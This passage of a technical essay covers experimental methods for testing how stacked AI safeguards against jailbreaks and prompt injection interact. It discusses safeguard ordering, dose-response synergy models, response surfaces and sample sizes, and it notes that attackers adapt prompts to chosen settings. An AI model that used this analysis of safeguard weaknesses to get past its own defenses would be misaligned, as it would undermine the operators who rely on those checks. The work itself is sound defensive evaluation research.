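The designs so far assume that the safeguards run in a fixed order. To study the effect of order, the evaluator chooses a set of safeguards and then varies the sequence in which they run. Four safeguards have 24 possible orders, five have 120 and seven have 5,040.

The usual model considers which member of each pair runs first. For safeguards *j* and *k*, let *z*ⱼₖ be +1 if *j* runs before *k* and −1 if it runs after. The model is:

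ASR = *β*₀ + the sum of *β*ⱼₖ*z*ⱼₖ over all pairs

Moving *j* from after *k* to before it therefore changes the predicted ASR by 2*β*ⱼₖ, if every other pair keeps its order. Four safeguards have six pairs, so the model has seven unknowns. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) gives a set of 12 of the 24 possible orders that estimates these unknowns as efficiently per run as testing all 24.

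Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou (2026), in *Exact optimality and foldover designs in order-of-addition experiments*, study what to do when the number of available runs doesn't match the size of a fully balanced set of orders. With four or more components, the size of such a set is always a multiple of 12. If an evaluator has room for one more run, adding any order to a balanced set gives the best possible design of that size by several standard measures. The evaluator can therefore add the order already in use without weakening the design.

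The model would detect the conflict between Chen and colleagues' marker and cleaner, in which the marker lengthened short text and the cleaner then deleted part of it. It would miss a problem that depends on what runs between them, for example if a third safeguard removed the markers before the cleaner ran. Georgiou and colleagues note that running every order together with its reverse keeps interactions between two pairwise orderings from biasing the estimates for single pairs, but the evaluator still can't tell what those interactions are.

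Some orders are also impossible, since an output filter can't run before the model has responded. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) adapts the method to such restrictions, using survey questions as its example.

### Three assumptions behind reduced designs

To justify leaving out combinations, experimenters rely on three rules of thumb:

- **Effect sparsity:** only a few factors have a substantial effect.
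- **Effect hierarchy:** main effects are usually more important than pair interactions, which are more important than interactions among three or more factors.
- **Effect heredity:** important interactions usually involve factors with large main effects.

Most of the evidence for these three patterns comes from physical experiments. Woods and Lewis find substantial support for hierarchy in these experiments but note that heredity sometimes fails in industry. A 2006 thesis by Li, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, analyzed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure how strongly each pattern appears.

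Li also found that interactions usually raised a result further when experimenters used main effects to raise it, but usually counteracted the reduction when they used main effects to lower it. Safeguards are meant to lower the ASR, so this pattern would predict antagonism on the additive scale, though much of it could be harmless diminishing returns.

Sparsity, the assumption that most effects are close to zero, is doubtful for a stack's main effects, because developers choose safeguards that they expect to work. Relying on it can make an experiment less sensitive. Sengupta's first set of 16 runs included no repeats from which to estimate noise, so Sengupta used a method that assumes sparsity. Many of the effects were real, and the method counted them as noise. Its noise estimate was about six times the one later obtained from repeated runs. Only three main effects stood out at first, compared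 with four main effects and six interactions after the runs were repeated.

A resolution V design depends most on the assumption of hierarchy. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* offers a test of whether the effects that a fraction would mix into its estimates are negligible, but the test needs data from the full design. A team could run all 32 combinations of five safeguards and use the result to judge whether a fraction would be reasonable for a similar set. As with other preliminary tests for interactions, the team should not use the result to choose how to analyze the same data.

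### Why heredity is risky for safeguards

Evaluators who rely on heredity may screen for large main effects, then study interactions only among the safeguards that pass. If a safeguard is useless alone but harmful when combined with others, this screen would exclude it from the interaction tests, and the harm would go undetected. The conflict would remain in the stack if the team deployed the safeguard anyway, perhaps because it reduces some other risk.

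In Meng and colleagues' tests on the small Llama model, for example, the unlearning method RMU lowered harmful responses by 1.5 points when used alone but raised them by 5.8 points when applied after DPO, so its main effect was an increase of only about 2 points. Researchers running a screening study could easily dismiss that as noise and never examine the interaction with DPO.

A balanced design is more likely to reveal harmful interactions than testing safeguards one at a time. If a safeguard does harm only when one particular other safeguard is present, half of that harm appears in its main effect. If two others must be present, a quarter appears. But a benefit in other combinations could cancel this out.

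Werling and colleagues demonstrate the difference with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle. The vehicle's angle affected this distance only when the car carrying the sensor was traveling fast. Testing one factor at a time, with every other factor at its low setting, missed this effect in all 100 tests. A full factorial design found it in 96 and also gave more precise estimates. Their framework keeps a weak factor if it affects several redundant parts of the system, because that factor might make them fail together. An evaluator could apply the same rule to any safeguard that changes text several other safeguards rely on.

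When Levy and colleagues dropped the 63 runs, they risked missing an interaction, as anyone who assumes heredity does. Their separate test showed that the indexing method did not improve search results on its own, but it did not rule out an effect in other systems.

### Five chosen stacks or a balanced fraction?

Chen and colleagues tested every subset of the four safeguards in each of five chosen stacks, keeping the order fixed. This gave them a complete factorial experiment within each stack, which avoided aliasing. They could also observe reversals directly by comparing configurations that differed by a single safeguard.

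This plan's weakness is that the five stacks contain only 27 of the 78 possible pairs of safeguards, so the experiment provides no information about the other 51. For example, it never combined Spotlighting with the tool filter. CommandSans also had more chances to conflict than most safeguards, because it appeared in four of the five stacks, while ten others appeared in only one.

A resolution V fraction would cover all 78 pairs. It has 256 configurations, and running 72 tests on each would take about as many tests as Chen and colleagues' main experiment. However, an average configuration would contain six or seven safeguards, and one stack of four had already almost stopped the agent from working. Many of the larger stacks would probably have an ASR close to zero because the agent could do nothing, which would leave little interaction to measure.

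Random selection can keep the stacks smaller. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) proposes drawing combinations at random, with an adjustable chance of including each factor. If every safeguard had a one-in-four chance of inclusion, the average stack would contain about three. Any two safeguards would appear together in only one in 16 configurations on average, so the evaluator would need more tests to estimate how they interact.

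A better choice of stacks could also cover every pair while keeping Chen and colleagues' direct comparisons. With the 13 safeguards numbered 0 to 12, the first stack contains 0, 1, 3 and 9. Adding 1 to each number, and returning to 0 after 12, gives the next stack. Repeating this until there are 13 stacks puts every pair together in exactly one of them.

Thirteen safeguards can be arranged in 13 groups of four so that each pair appears together in exactly one group. Testing every subset of these groups would take 157 configurations, including the system with no safeguards. A budget of about 18,400 tests would allow about 117 per configuration. This plan would cover every pair but only 52 of the 286 possible sets of three, and it would test each set in only one order. An evaluator could use it to find suspicious pairs, then test those pairs in both orders and with other safeguards present.

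## How should safeguards with adjustable strength be tested together?

Evaluators should test adjustable safeguards at three or more strengths, alone and together, because two safeguards can work well together at one setting and interfere at another. The designs described so far treat every safeguard as either on or off, but an operator can also make a filter stricter or give a model more safety training, much as a doctor can change a drug's dose. Pharmacologists and industrial statisticians have developed methods for this kind of test, but some safeguards violate those methods' assumptions.

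### A conflict that appears only at high strength

Suppose safeguard A is activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to make it refuse more often, and safeguard B is extra safety training. Medium strength is half of high strength. The ASRs in the table are invented.

| | No B | B medium | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 50% | 30% | 14% |
| A medium | 30% | 20% | 14% |
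| A high | 14% | 14% | 18% |

In an on-off test at medium strength, the pair has an ASR of 20%, close to the 18% that Bliss independence predicts, so the evaluator sees no sign of conflict. At high strength, either safeguard alone has an ASR of 14% and the pair has 18%, which is a reversal. Perhaps the two together push the model's activations outside the range in which it reliably refuses. An evaluator who tests only at medium strength would miss this conflict, and one who tests only at high strength could wrongly conclude that A and B conflict at every setting.

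A filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks or deletes text, can matter in the same way. A cleaner that deletes only obvious commands might leave another safeguard's delimiters alone but delete them at a stricter setting. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, whether a model learned honesty or evasion could depend on the lie detector's sensitivity.

Testing each safeguard at only two strengths is rarely enough. In *Analysis of drug combinations*, Foucquier and Guedj (2015) warn that experiments with fewer than three doses of any drug are unlikely to demonstrate synergy, because researchers need to know the shape of each drug's dose-effect curve.

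### Giving more agents a safety prompt

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) varied how many agents received a safeguard and reported an "alignment backfire". In each simulation, ten agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility under growing pressure, including sexual coercion. Of these, 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 received a prompt telling them to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran 15 simulations at each level in English and 15 in Japanese, 150 in total.

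The outcome was a "collective pathology" score based on keywords and text markers. It rises with sexual content and private monologue, and falls with protective language. The scores appear to be standardized within each language, so only the trends can be compared across languages.

| Agents with the safety prompt | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.32 | −0.34 |
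| 5 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 of 10 | −1.22 | 1.00 |

The score fell steadily in English and rose steadily in Japanese. In English, the first two agents with the prompt accounted for 38% of the total fall. But tests for a curved relationship found nothing significant in either language, and a follow-up with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages found no threshold. An all-or-nothing test would therefore also have shown a fall in English and a rise in Japanese.

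The evidence for a backfire is limited. The Japanese result was only just significant (*p* = 0.038), and it did not appear in GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model. This study was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered. The safety prompt was always in English, so the language mismatch could have caused the result. The score also doesn't measure harm directly. In the 16-language follow-up, private monologue alone explained why the score rose in some languages and fell in others.

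Fukui also reports that a "dissociation" index rose with the number of prompted agents in 15 of the 16 languages, and concludes that there is "no safe dose". But this index rises when agents use more protective language and less sexual content, which is what the prompt asks for, so the increase could mean only that the prompt worked.

The experiment varied only one safeguard, the safety prompt, by changing how many agents received it, which is closer to coverage than to strength. A later experiment added an instruction to address individuals by name, but Fukui never tested that instruction without the safety prompt. One of the four measurements needed for a pair is missing, so we can't calculate an interaction.

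### Combining a safeguard with itself

To judge a pair of safeguards at several strengths, an evaluator can use Loewe additivity, a null model that compares strengths instead of success rates. It is based on the idea that a safeguard combined with itself must show no interaction. Suppose steering at strength 8 lowers the ASR to 10%. Adding the same pattern twice at the same layer, at strengths 5 and 3, is the same as adding it once at strength 8, so it also lowers the ASR to 10%. As fractions of the full strength, the two strengths add up to 1 (5/8 + 3/8 = 1).

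Now replace the second portion with a different safeguard, B, which alone reaches an ASR of 10% at strength 4. Four units of B do the work of eight units of A, so each unit of B is worth two of A. With B at strength 3, worth six units of A, the pair should need only two units of A itself. In general, a pair is Loewe-additive if:

*d*₁/*D*₁ + *d*₂/*D*₂ = 1

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the strengths that the pair needs to reach a chosen ASR, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the strengths that each safeguard needs to reach it alone. The left side is the combination index. An index below 1 means synergy, because the pair needs less strength than expected, and an index above 1 means antagonism.

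We can graph the rule with A's strength on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. A straight line joins 8 on A's axis to 4 on B's axis. If the pair is Loewe-additive, every combination on that line gives an ASR of 10%. Pharmacologists call a line of equal effect an isobole. If the safeguards are antagonistic, the isobole curves away from the origin, because the pair needs more strength than the straight line predicts. If they are synergistic, it curves toward the origin.

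*An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* (Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif, 2017) derives the equation similarly and points out that the derivation assumes a constant exchange rate. If a unit of B is worth two units of A at one ASR but three at another, converting B's strength into A's may give a different prediction from converting A's into B's. Some pharmacologists think constant rates are rare.

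### An example with false refusals as the dose

Two filters may have thresholds on unrelated scales, so an evaluator could measure each filter's strength by the false refusals it causes alone. Suppose filter A alone reaches an ASR of 10% when it is strict enough to refuse 8% of harmless requests, while filter B alone reaches it at 4%. Together, they reach 10% with A at its 5% setting and B at its 3% setting. The index is:

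5/8 + 3/4 = 1.375

The pair is antagonistic by this measure because it needs 37.5% more strength than Loewe additivity predicts. If the safeguards were additive, settings of about 3.6% and 2.2%, which keep the same proportions, would have been enough.

If false refusals are the only downside, the operator should run B alone. B reaches the target while refusing 4% of harmless requests, whereas the pair refuses between 5% and 8%, depending on how often both filters refuse the same harmless request.

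Even a perfectly additive pair might not be worth running. With B set to a 3% false refusal rate, the pair would need A at 2%, and together they would refuse between 3% and 5% of harmless requests, depending on how many of their mistakes overlap. The pair is better than B alone only if enough of them do. The index doesn't show whether they do, because it uses each filter's separate false refusal rate. The operator also needs the pair's own rate, which can be higher than the separate rates suggest, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with their seven safeguards.

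### Are false refusals a valid common currency?

The index doesn't require a shared unit, because each fraction compares a safeguard only with itself. An evaluator could measure steering by its numerical strength and safety training by its number of steps. A shared unit helps only when the operator compares the safeguards' costs.

However, the choice of scale can change the conclusion. Suppose filter A has a dial that reads 10 at its 8% setting and 2 at its 5% setting. If we used these readings for A, the index would be 2/10 + 3/4 = 0.95, and the same pair would look slightly synergistic.

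On a good scale, doses add up. Steering strength adds up if both doses use the same pattern at the same layer. Training steps may roughly add up, since 500 steps followed by 500 more resemble 1,000 steps if nothing else about the training changes.

False refusal rates fail the test as a measure of dose. If we run two copies of filter A, one at its 8% setting and one at its 4% setting, the stricter copy blocks everything that the other would. The pair has the same ASR as the stricter copy alone, 10%, so its index is 8/8 + 4/8 = 1.5. Under Loewe's rule, the filter would count as antagonistic with itself, which is the mistake the rule is supposed to avoid.

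The index of 1.375 in the example therefore doesn't show that one filter stops the other from working, because filters that don't affect each other but catch many of the same attacks can have an index anywhere between 1 and 2.

A single fraction above 1 would be stronger evidence. If A needed its 9% setting to reach the target with B but only its 8% setting without B, adding B would have made the system less safe, assuming that a stricter setting of A alone never lets more attacks through. Any index above 2 must include a fraction above 1.

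### When Loewe and Bliss disagree

Foucquier and Guedj describe a simulated drug that has 25% of its possible effect at a dose of 4 and 91% at a dose of 8. Suppose a researcher divides a dose of 8 equally between two tubes and treats the two halves as different drugs. Bliss independence predicts an effect of 1 − 0.75² = 44%, so the actual 91% looks like strong synergy, whereas Loewe additivity correctly indicates no interaction.

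Bliss can also falsely suggest antagonism if the curve flattens early. If steering stops 60% of attacks at strength 4 and 70% at strength 8, Bliss predicts that two portions of strength 4 will together stop 84%, so the actual 70% looks like antagonism. The two rules agree if each extra unit of strength stops the same fraction of the attacks that still succeed.

In the table of steering and safety training, Loewe predicts an ASR of 14% when both are at medium strength, because half of one high dose plus half of the other should equal a full dose. Bliss predicts 18%. The measured ASR is 20%, which is further above Loewe's prediction than Bliss's, so an evaluator who used Loewe would have more reason to investigate before trying the high settings.

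Loewe suits this pair because both safeguards change the model's activations. But Loewe gives no prediction if one safeguard can't reach the target alone. For example, a text filter may never lower the ASR to 10% for attacks hidden in images, so the filter has no value of *D*.

### Chou and Talalay's method

To calculate the index at any ASR, an evaluator needs a curve for each safeguard. *Drug combination studies and their synergy quantification using the Chou-Talalay method* (2010) describes the most popular approach, which uses the median-effect equation:

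share affected / share unaffected = (*D*/*D*ₘ)^*m*

*D* is the dose, *D*ₘ is the dose that produces half the full effect, and *m* sets the steepness of the curve. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which makes it easy to fit.

Suppose the undefended model in the filter example has an ASR of 80%. Filter A lowers it to 40% at its 2% setting and to 10% at its 8% setting. At 2%, A stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so *D*ₘ = 2. At 8%, it stops seven for every one it lets through, so 4^*m* = 7 and *m* is about 1.4. The equation predicts that A will reach an ASR of 20% at a setting of about 4.4%. After fitting B and the pair in the same way, the evaluator could calculate the index for a range of target ASRs.

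By 2017, researchers had cited the method more than 7,000 times, according to Roell and colleagues. They also report William Greco's old objection that the straight line often fits poorly and can lead to wrong conclusions.

ComboSyn's *Addendum for Pitfalls, Common Errors, and Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the method, states that researchers always need a separate curve for each drug, which is good advice for safeguards too. The guide also judges synergy by the index rather than by statistical significance. That is poor advice for AI evaluators, who estimate the ASR from a limited number of attacks, so an index of 1.1 could easily be due to chance.

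Wooten, Meyer and colleagues (2021) argue in *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* that the method contains a mathematical error. For two drugs that can't act on the same target at once, they say we should raise each dose to a power and then add the results, whereas Chou and Talalay added the doses first. With a power of 2 and each drug at half its *D*ₘ, their formula gives a ratio of affected to unaffected cells of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, or a predicted effect of 33%. Chou and Talalay's formula gives (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, or a predicted effect of 50%.

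The better formula for safeguards depends on how their strengths combine. Two portions of the same steering pattern add up before they affect the model, so Chou and Talalay's version is right for them. It may be wrong for safeguards that act separately.

A more practical problem is that the median-effect equation assumes a high enough dose stops every attack, but some safeguards have a limited maximum effect. If a filter never gets the ASR below 20%, for example, both the fitted curve and the index will be wrong.

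### Separating potency from maximum effect

A pair of drugs can gain in one respect and lose in another, which a single index may hide. Wooten and colleagues propose a model, MuSyC, that measures two main kinds of interaction. Potency changes when one drug raises or lowers the dose at which the other has half its full effect. Efficacy changes when very high doses of both drugs do more or less than the better drug alone. The model can also measure changes in the steepness of the curves, but including these did not improve its fit to the researchers' data.

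Imagine that the undefended ASR is 80%, and that the strictest usable settings lower it to 20% with A, 30% with B and 26% with both. The change in efficacy is:

(20 − 26) / (80 − 20) = −0.10

The pair's maximum benefit is a tenth lower than A's. But B might also make A more potent, so that A reaches half its maximum effect at half the usual strength. An operator who wants few false refusals might then prefer the pair at weak settings, while one who wants the lowest possible ASR should use A alone.

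MuSyC can also detect interference in only one direction. In one strain of malaria, mefloquine made halofantrine more potent, but halofantrine made mefloquine less potent. A single Bliss score would not show this. Knowing the direction of interference between safeguards would help a developer decide which one to repair.

Wooten and colleagues suggest concentrating measurements of two-drug combinations around eight points. In four of them, each drug is either absent or at a very high dose. In the other four, one drug is at its half-effect dose and the other is either absent or at a very high dose. Eight settings would be manageable for testing two safeguards, though each would still need repeated measurements because of noise.

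Wooten and colleagues also reject the idea that a good null model must show no interaction between a drug and itself. In data on cancer drugs, Loewe scores leaned toward synergy when the individual drugs had shallow dose-response curves. For example, the combination of doxorubicin and mk-4827 was synergistic under Loewe but showed losses in both potency and efficacy under MuSyC. However, the researchers judged this bias by MuSyC's own predictions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that MuSyC is right.

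MuSyC fitted most of the drug data reasonably well, but it assumes smooth, S-shaped curves and drugs taken at the same time. Safeguards often act one after another, so an evaluator would need a separate fit for each order. The number of interaction parameters also grows quickly, from 5 for two drugs to 22 for three and 176 for five.

### Fitting a response surface

In 1951, the statisticians George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced response surface methodology, which doesn't require a theory of how doses combine. The evaluator measures the ASR at several settings and fits a quadratic equation:

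ASR = *β*₀ + *β*₁A + *β*₂B + *β*₁₁A² + *β*₂₂B² + *β*₁₂AB

The squared terms let each safeguard's effect grow or shrink as its strength increases. The cross term, *β*₁₂AB, describes how one safeguard's effect changes with the other's strength. An on-off design can estimate the cross term but not the squared terms, which require testing each safeguard at three or more strengths.

A central composite design is an efficient way to choose the settings. It has three parts:

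- The corners are the combinations of low and high settings from an ordinary factorial design.
- At the star points, one safeguard takes an extreme setting while the others stay at their middle settings.
- At the center, every safeguard has its middle setting.

Star points usually lie outside the range of the corners, but a safeguard can't have less than zero strength, so here they lie on the edge of the range. *Chapter 11. Supplemental Text Material*, from a textbook on experimental design, recommends testing the center point three to five times, which makes predictions near the middle more precise. The repeats also show how noisy the results are.

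Testing every combination of five safeguards at three strengths each would take 243 configurations. A central composite design could use 16 corners from a half fraction, 10 star points and the center. These 27 configurations are enough to estimate the equation's 21 coefficients.

For two safeguards, the design can cover the same nine settings as the table of steering and safety training. If we write −1 for off, 0 for medium and +1 for high, the nine ASRs fit this equation exactly:

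ASR = 20 − 8A − 8B + 2A² + 2B² + 10AB

Real results would be noisier. With B off, strengthening A keeps lowering the ASR until A reaches its high setting, but with B at high strength, strengthening A beyond a quarter of its high setting raises the ASR.

The surface is level at one point, where both safeguards are at about 79% of high strength and the ASR is 15.4%. From there, the ASR rises if the operator strengthens both safeguards or weakens both, and falls if the operator strengthens one and weakens the other. This saddle shape means that A and B interfere at high strengths, and that the operator should choose one of them to be strong.

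A positive cross term is not enough to show interference. If its coefficient were 4 instead of 10, the last three terms would combine into 2(A + B)², and the ASR would depend only on the total strength. The safeguards would be Loewe-additive, and the surface would have a straight valley (or a ridge, for a measure where higher is better). Along a valley or ridge, the operator can replace some of A with B without changing the result, which suggests that the safeguards are substitutes. A saddle suggests that they interfere with each other.

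Small errors in the coefficients can make a valley in the fitted surface look like a saddle. *Chapter 3 Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, from an online textbook, therefore advises carefully checking the coefficients' standard errors before deciding what to test next. The evaluator should also rerun the settings where the ASR seems to rise, and fit a separate surface to the false refusal rate. The operator can then look for the lowest ASR among the settings with an acceptable false refusal rate.

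### Where smooth curves fail

These methods work best when attack success rates are moderate, but developers want rates close to zero. A quadratic equation can predict a negative rate. Fitting the log-odds avoids that problem, but a setting at which no attack succeeds has no finite log-odds. Chou and Talalay's method has to discard such results, even though they come from the settings that look safest.

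Predicting the strength needed for a very low ASR is also unreliable. In the filter example, the median-effect equation predicts that A will need a setting with 45% false refusals to reach an ASR of 1%. That prediction uses a steepness of 1.4. The figure would be 76% if the true steepness were 1.2, or 31% if it were 1.6. The evaluator has to test settings near the target instead of extending a curve from weaker ones.

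The effect of some safeguards also changes abruptly. If a classifier gives most attacks nearly the same score, a tiny change in its threshold can block almost all of them or almost none. A quadratic surface would show this jump as a gradual change. A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no adjustable strength.

For filters that block whole requests in a single exchange, the evaluator can run the filters once without blocking anything, save their scores and the model's responses, and then calculate the result for every pair of thresholds. The evaluator needs a new run at each setting if a safeguard edits text or if an agent's next step depends on what a filter blocked.

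Attackers create a harder problem because they can change the surface after the evaluator measures it. The lowest point marks the settings at which one set of attacks succeeded least often, but an attacker who knows those settings will look for prompts that succeed there, as Chen and colleagues did when they wrote attacks for particular stacks. An evaluator should therefore let attackers adapt to the chosen settings and to several nearby ones, with the same effort at each. If the best settings change, the evaluator can no longer safely use the old surface to choose them.

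## How much data, and which attacks, does a reliable verdict need?

To detect a 10-point interaction between two safeguards, an evaluator usually needs several hundred independent attempts in each of the four conditions. If attacks rarely succeed, any interaction will be much smaller than 10 points, and detecting it can take well over a thousand attempts per condition. The evaluator can test how the safeguards affect each other by using the same attacks in every condition, or test what a determined attacker could achieve by searching for new attacks in each one.

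### The standard error of a contrast

If the true ASR in a condition is *p*, an estimate from *n* independent attempts has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The interaction contrast adds two such estimates and subtracts two others. The variances add up either way, so the contrast's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is:

SE = √([*p*₀₀(1 − *p*₀₀) + *p*₁₀(1 − *p*₁₀) + *p*₀₁(1 − *p*₀₁) + *p*₁₁(1 − *p*₁₁)] / *n*)

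In the earlier example, the ASR was 80% with neither safeguard, 40% with A, 20% with B and 15% with both. The four p(1 − p) terms are 0.16, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.1275, which add up to 0.6875. With 100 attempts per condition, the standard error is 8.3 points, so the measured contrast could be off by 16 points.

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). For a contrast of 0.10:

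*n* = 2.8² × 0.6875 / 0.10² ≈ 540

That is 540 attempts per condition, or 2,160 in total. A contrast half as large would need four times as many.

The contrast in the example is 35 points, and 44 attempts per condition are enough to detect it. But Bliss independence alone would produce a contrast of 30 points. To show that the stack's 15% ASR differs from the 10% that Bliss predicts, the evaluator needs about 545 attempts per condition, if the analysis uses the logarithms of the ASRs. To show that the stack's ASR is lower than the 20% for B alone, the evaluator needs about 900 attempts in each of those two conditions.

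### Why interactions need more data than main effects

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) explained the problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A main effect compares one half of the data with the other. An interaction compares two differences, each based on half of the data, which doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment needs 4² = 16 times as much data to estimate the interaction with the same relative precision.

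An experiment with 80% power to detect the main effect would have only 10% power to detect this interaction. If the interaction were statistically significant, its estimated size would on average be more than three times too large.

The factor of 16 depends on assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. In a follow-up post, Gelman (2023) considers a treatment with an average effect of 20. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the factor is 16. If the effects are 10 and 30, the factor is 4, and if they are 0 and 40, the interaction needs no more data than the main effect.

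Additive contrasts between safeguards can be large because a safeguard has less left to stop when another is already working. In the example, A lowers the ASR by 40 points alone and by 5 points alongside B, so the contrast is 35 points, larger than A's main effect of 22.5 points. The departure from Bliss is much harder to detect. Detecting it takes about 20 times as many attempts as detecting A's main effect, which takes about 27 per condition.

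Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common practice of claiming an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. Suppose A significantly lowers the ASR of the undefended model but has no significant effect when B is present. The second effect may just be estimated less precisely, so the evaluator has to test the difference between the two effects. If B removed 70% of A's effect, detecting that loss would take four times as many attempts per condition as detecting A's effect alone.

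### Using the same prompts in every condition

An evaluator can reduce the error by running the same prompts in all four conditions and calculating a contrast for each prompt. The standard error then depends on how much those contrasts vary. A prompt that succeeds in all four conditions has a contrast of zero, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models.

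Suppose each prompt gives the same result every time, and 35 of 100 prompts have a contrast of 1 while the rest have a contrast of 0, which is one pattern that fits the example's four ASRs. The variance is then 0.2275 instead of 0.6875, so about 180 prompts would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, compared with 540 if each condition used different prompts.

Real models' answers vary more from one try to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this variation usually causes more error in paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On a test of 164 programming questions, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points with separate samples, 8 with paired questions, and 2 to 4 when the evaluator also averaged repeated answers.

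Miller's formula for two models extends to four conditions:

variance of the contrast = (*ω*² + (*σ*₀₀² + *σ*₁₀² + *σ*₀₁² + *σ*₁₁²)/*K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *K* is the number of times each prompt runs in each condition. *ω*² measures how much the true contrast differs between prompts, and each *σ*² measures how much results vary when the same prompt runs again. Running each prompt more times reduces only the *σ*² terms, so beyond a certain point new prompts help more. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because that changes the system under test.

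### Prompts as random effects

Ten rewordings of one harmful request provide less evidence than ten different requests. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 54 requests, and the contrasts for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 540 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 98 independent ones (540 / [1 + 9 × 0.5]). On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

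The usual remedy is to treat requests as random effects, meaning a sample from a larger population of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this by giving each harmful request its own level of difficulty, and these differences in difficulty accounted for 69% of the variance in their model. But in their model, a safeguard changes the log-odds of success equally for every request. To test an interaction, the analyst should also let the safeguards' separate and joint effects vary between requests, or the standard error may be too small.

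A simpler option is to resample whole requests, with all their rewordings, and measure how much the contrast changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this method for questions with six versions each. But according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), such corrections underestimate the error when there are only a few independent groups. For example, if every attack comes from one of three templates, the evaluator learns little about how the safeguards would interact on a fourth.

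### Errors that more attempts do not reduce

Some errors affect every attempt in a condition, such as those caused by the choice of AI grader or the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in tests that included a safety application, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices.

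A grader with the same error rates in every condition can still create a false interaction. Suppose it recognizes 90% of successful attacks but also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. If the true ASRs are 80% with no safeguards, 40% and 20% with each safeguard alone, and 10% with both, as Bliss predicts, the measured ones will be 74%, 42%, 26% and 18%. From these measurements, Bliss would predict 15% for the stack instead of 18%, so the safeguards would look slightly antagonistic. The additive contrast keeps its sign but shrinks to 80% of its true size.

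The grader's mistakes may also differ between conditions, for example because one safeguard changes the style of the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. A grader with 80% accuracy on each could still report ASRs of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Evaluators should check the grader against human judgments separately in each condition.

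Training adds another shared error. Suppose A and B are training methods, and repeating any training run with a new random seed typically changes the ASR by 3 points. The evaluator needs three trained models, one with A, one with B and one with both, and their combined error is √3 × 3 = 5.2 points. With one run of each, the smallest reliably detectable contrast would be at least about 15 points, however many prompts the evaluator used. Four runs of each would lower that limit to about 7 points.

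If B is a filter, the evaluator can cancel much of the error from training by testing the same trained model with and without the filter. Kaplan also found differences of up to about 3 points when the same model ran on different server instances, which is a reason to test all four conditions together.

### When almost no attacks succeed

A strong safeguard can hide interactions by leaving almost no successful attacks to measure. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, 3% of attacks succeeded against the guard model alone. Suppose a second safeguard is expected to halve that rate to 1.5%, but does nothing when the guard is present. An evaluator would need about 1,500 attempts in each condition to tell 3% from 1.5%. With 100, they would be comparing about three successes with one or two.

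A measured ASR of zero still leaves the true rate uncertain. None of the 300 attempts against the full seven-safeguard stack on Llama succeeded, but the same attack could have a true success rate of about 1%.

A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the safeguards. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even with no defense, so every defense seemed to work. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend two quick checks before the main experiment: attack the undefended model, and send it harmless requests. If almost no attacks succeed or the model refuses almost every harmless request, the evaluator should change the test.

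One remedy is to leave out the dominant safeguard, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. This can reveal a much larger effect, as it did in an experiment by Kaplan, who trained a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether the model would seek more resources or power than it needed. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points below that of a model trained on good advice. With reasoning turned off, the gap was 30 points. The drawback is that the test can't detect conflicts involving the omitted safeguard.

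Another remedy is to put the same safeguards around a model that is easier to attack, but the results may not transfer. On identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed's perturbation aggregator lowered the attack success rate against Vicuna from 76% to 54%. Against Llama, using prompts from the corresponding search, the rate was 15% without the aggregator and 17% with it.

The evaluator can also grade outcomes instead of recording only success or failure. Kaplan had a model rate answers from 1 to 7, and Lee and colleagues used a power plant simulator that records when a safety function is degraded as well as when it is lost. Grading can reveal partial changes, but a change in the score may not mean a change in real harm. It also helps little with a filter that replaces nearly every answer with the same refusal, because the refusals will all get the same score.

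### Testing many pairs

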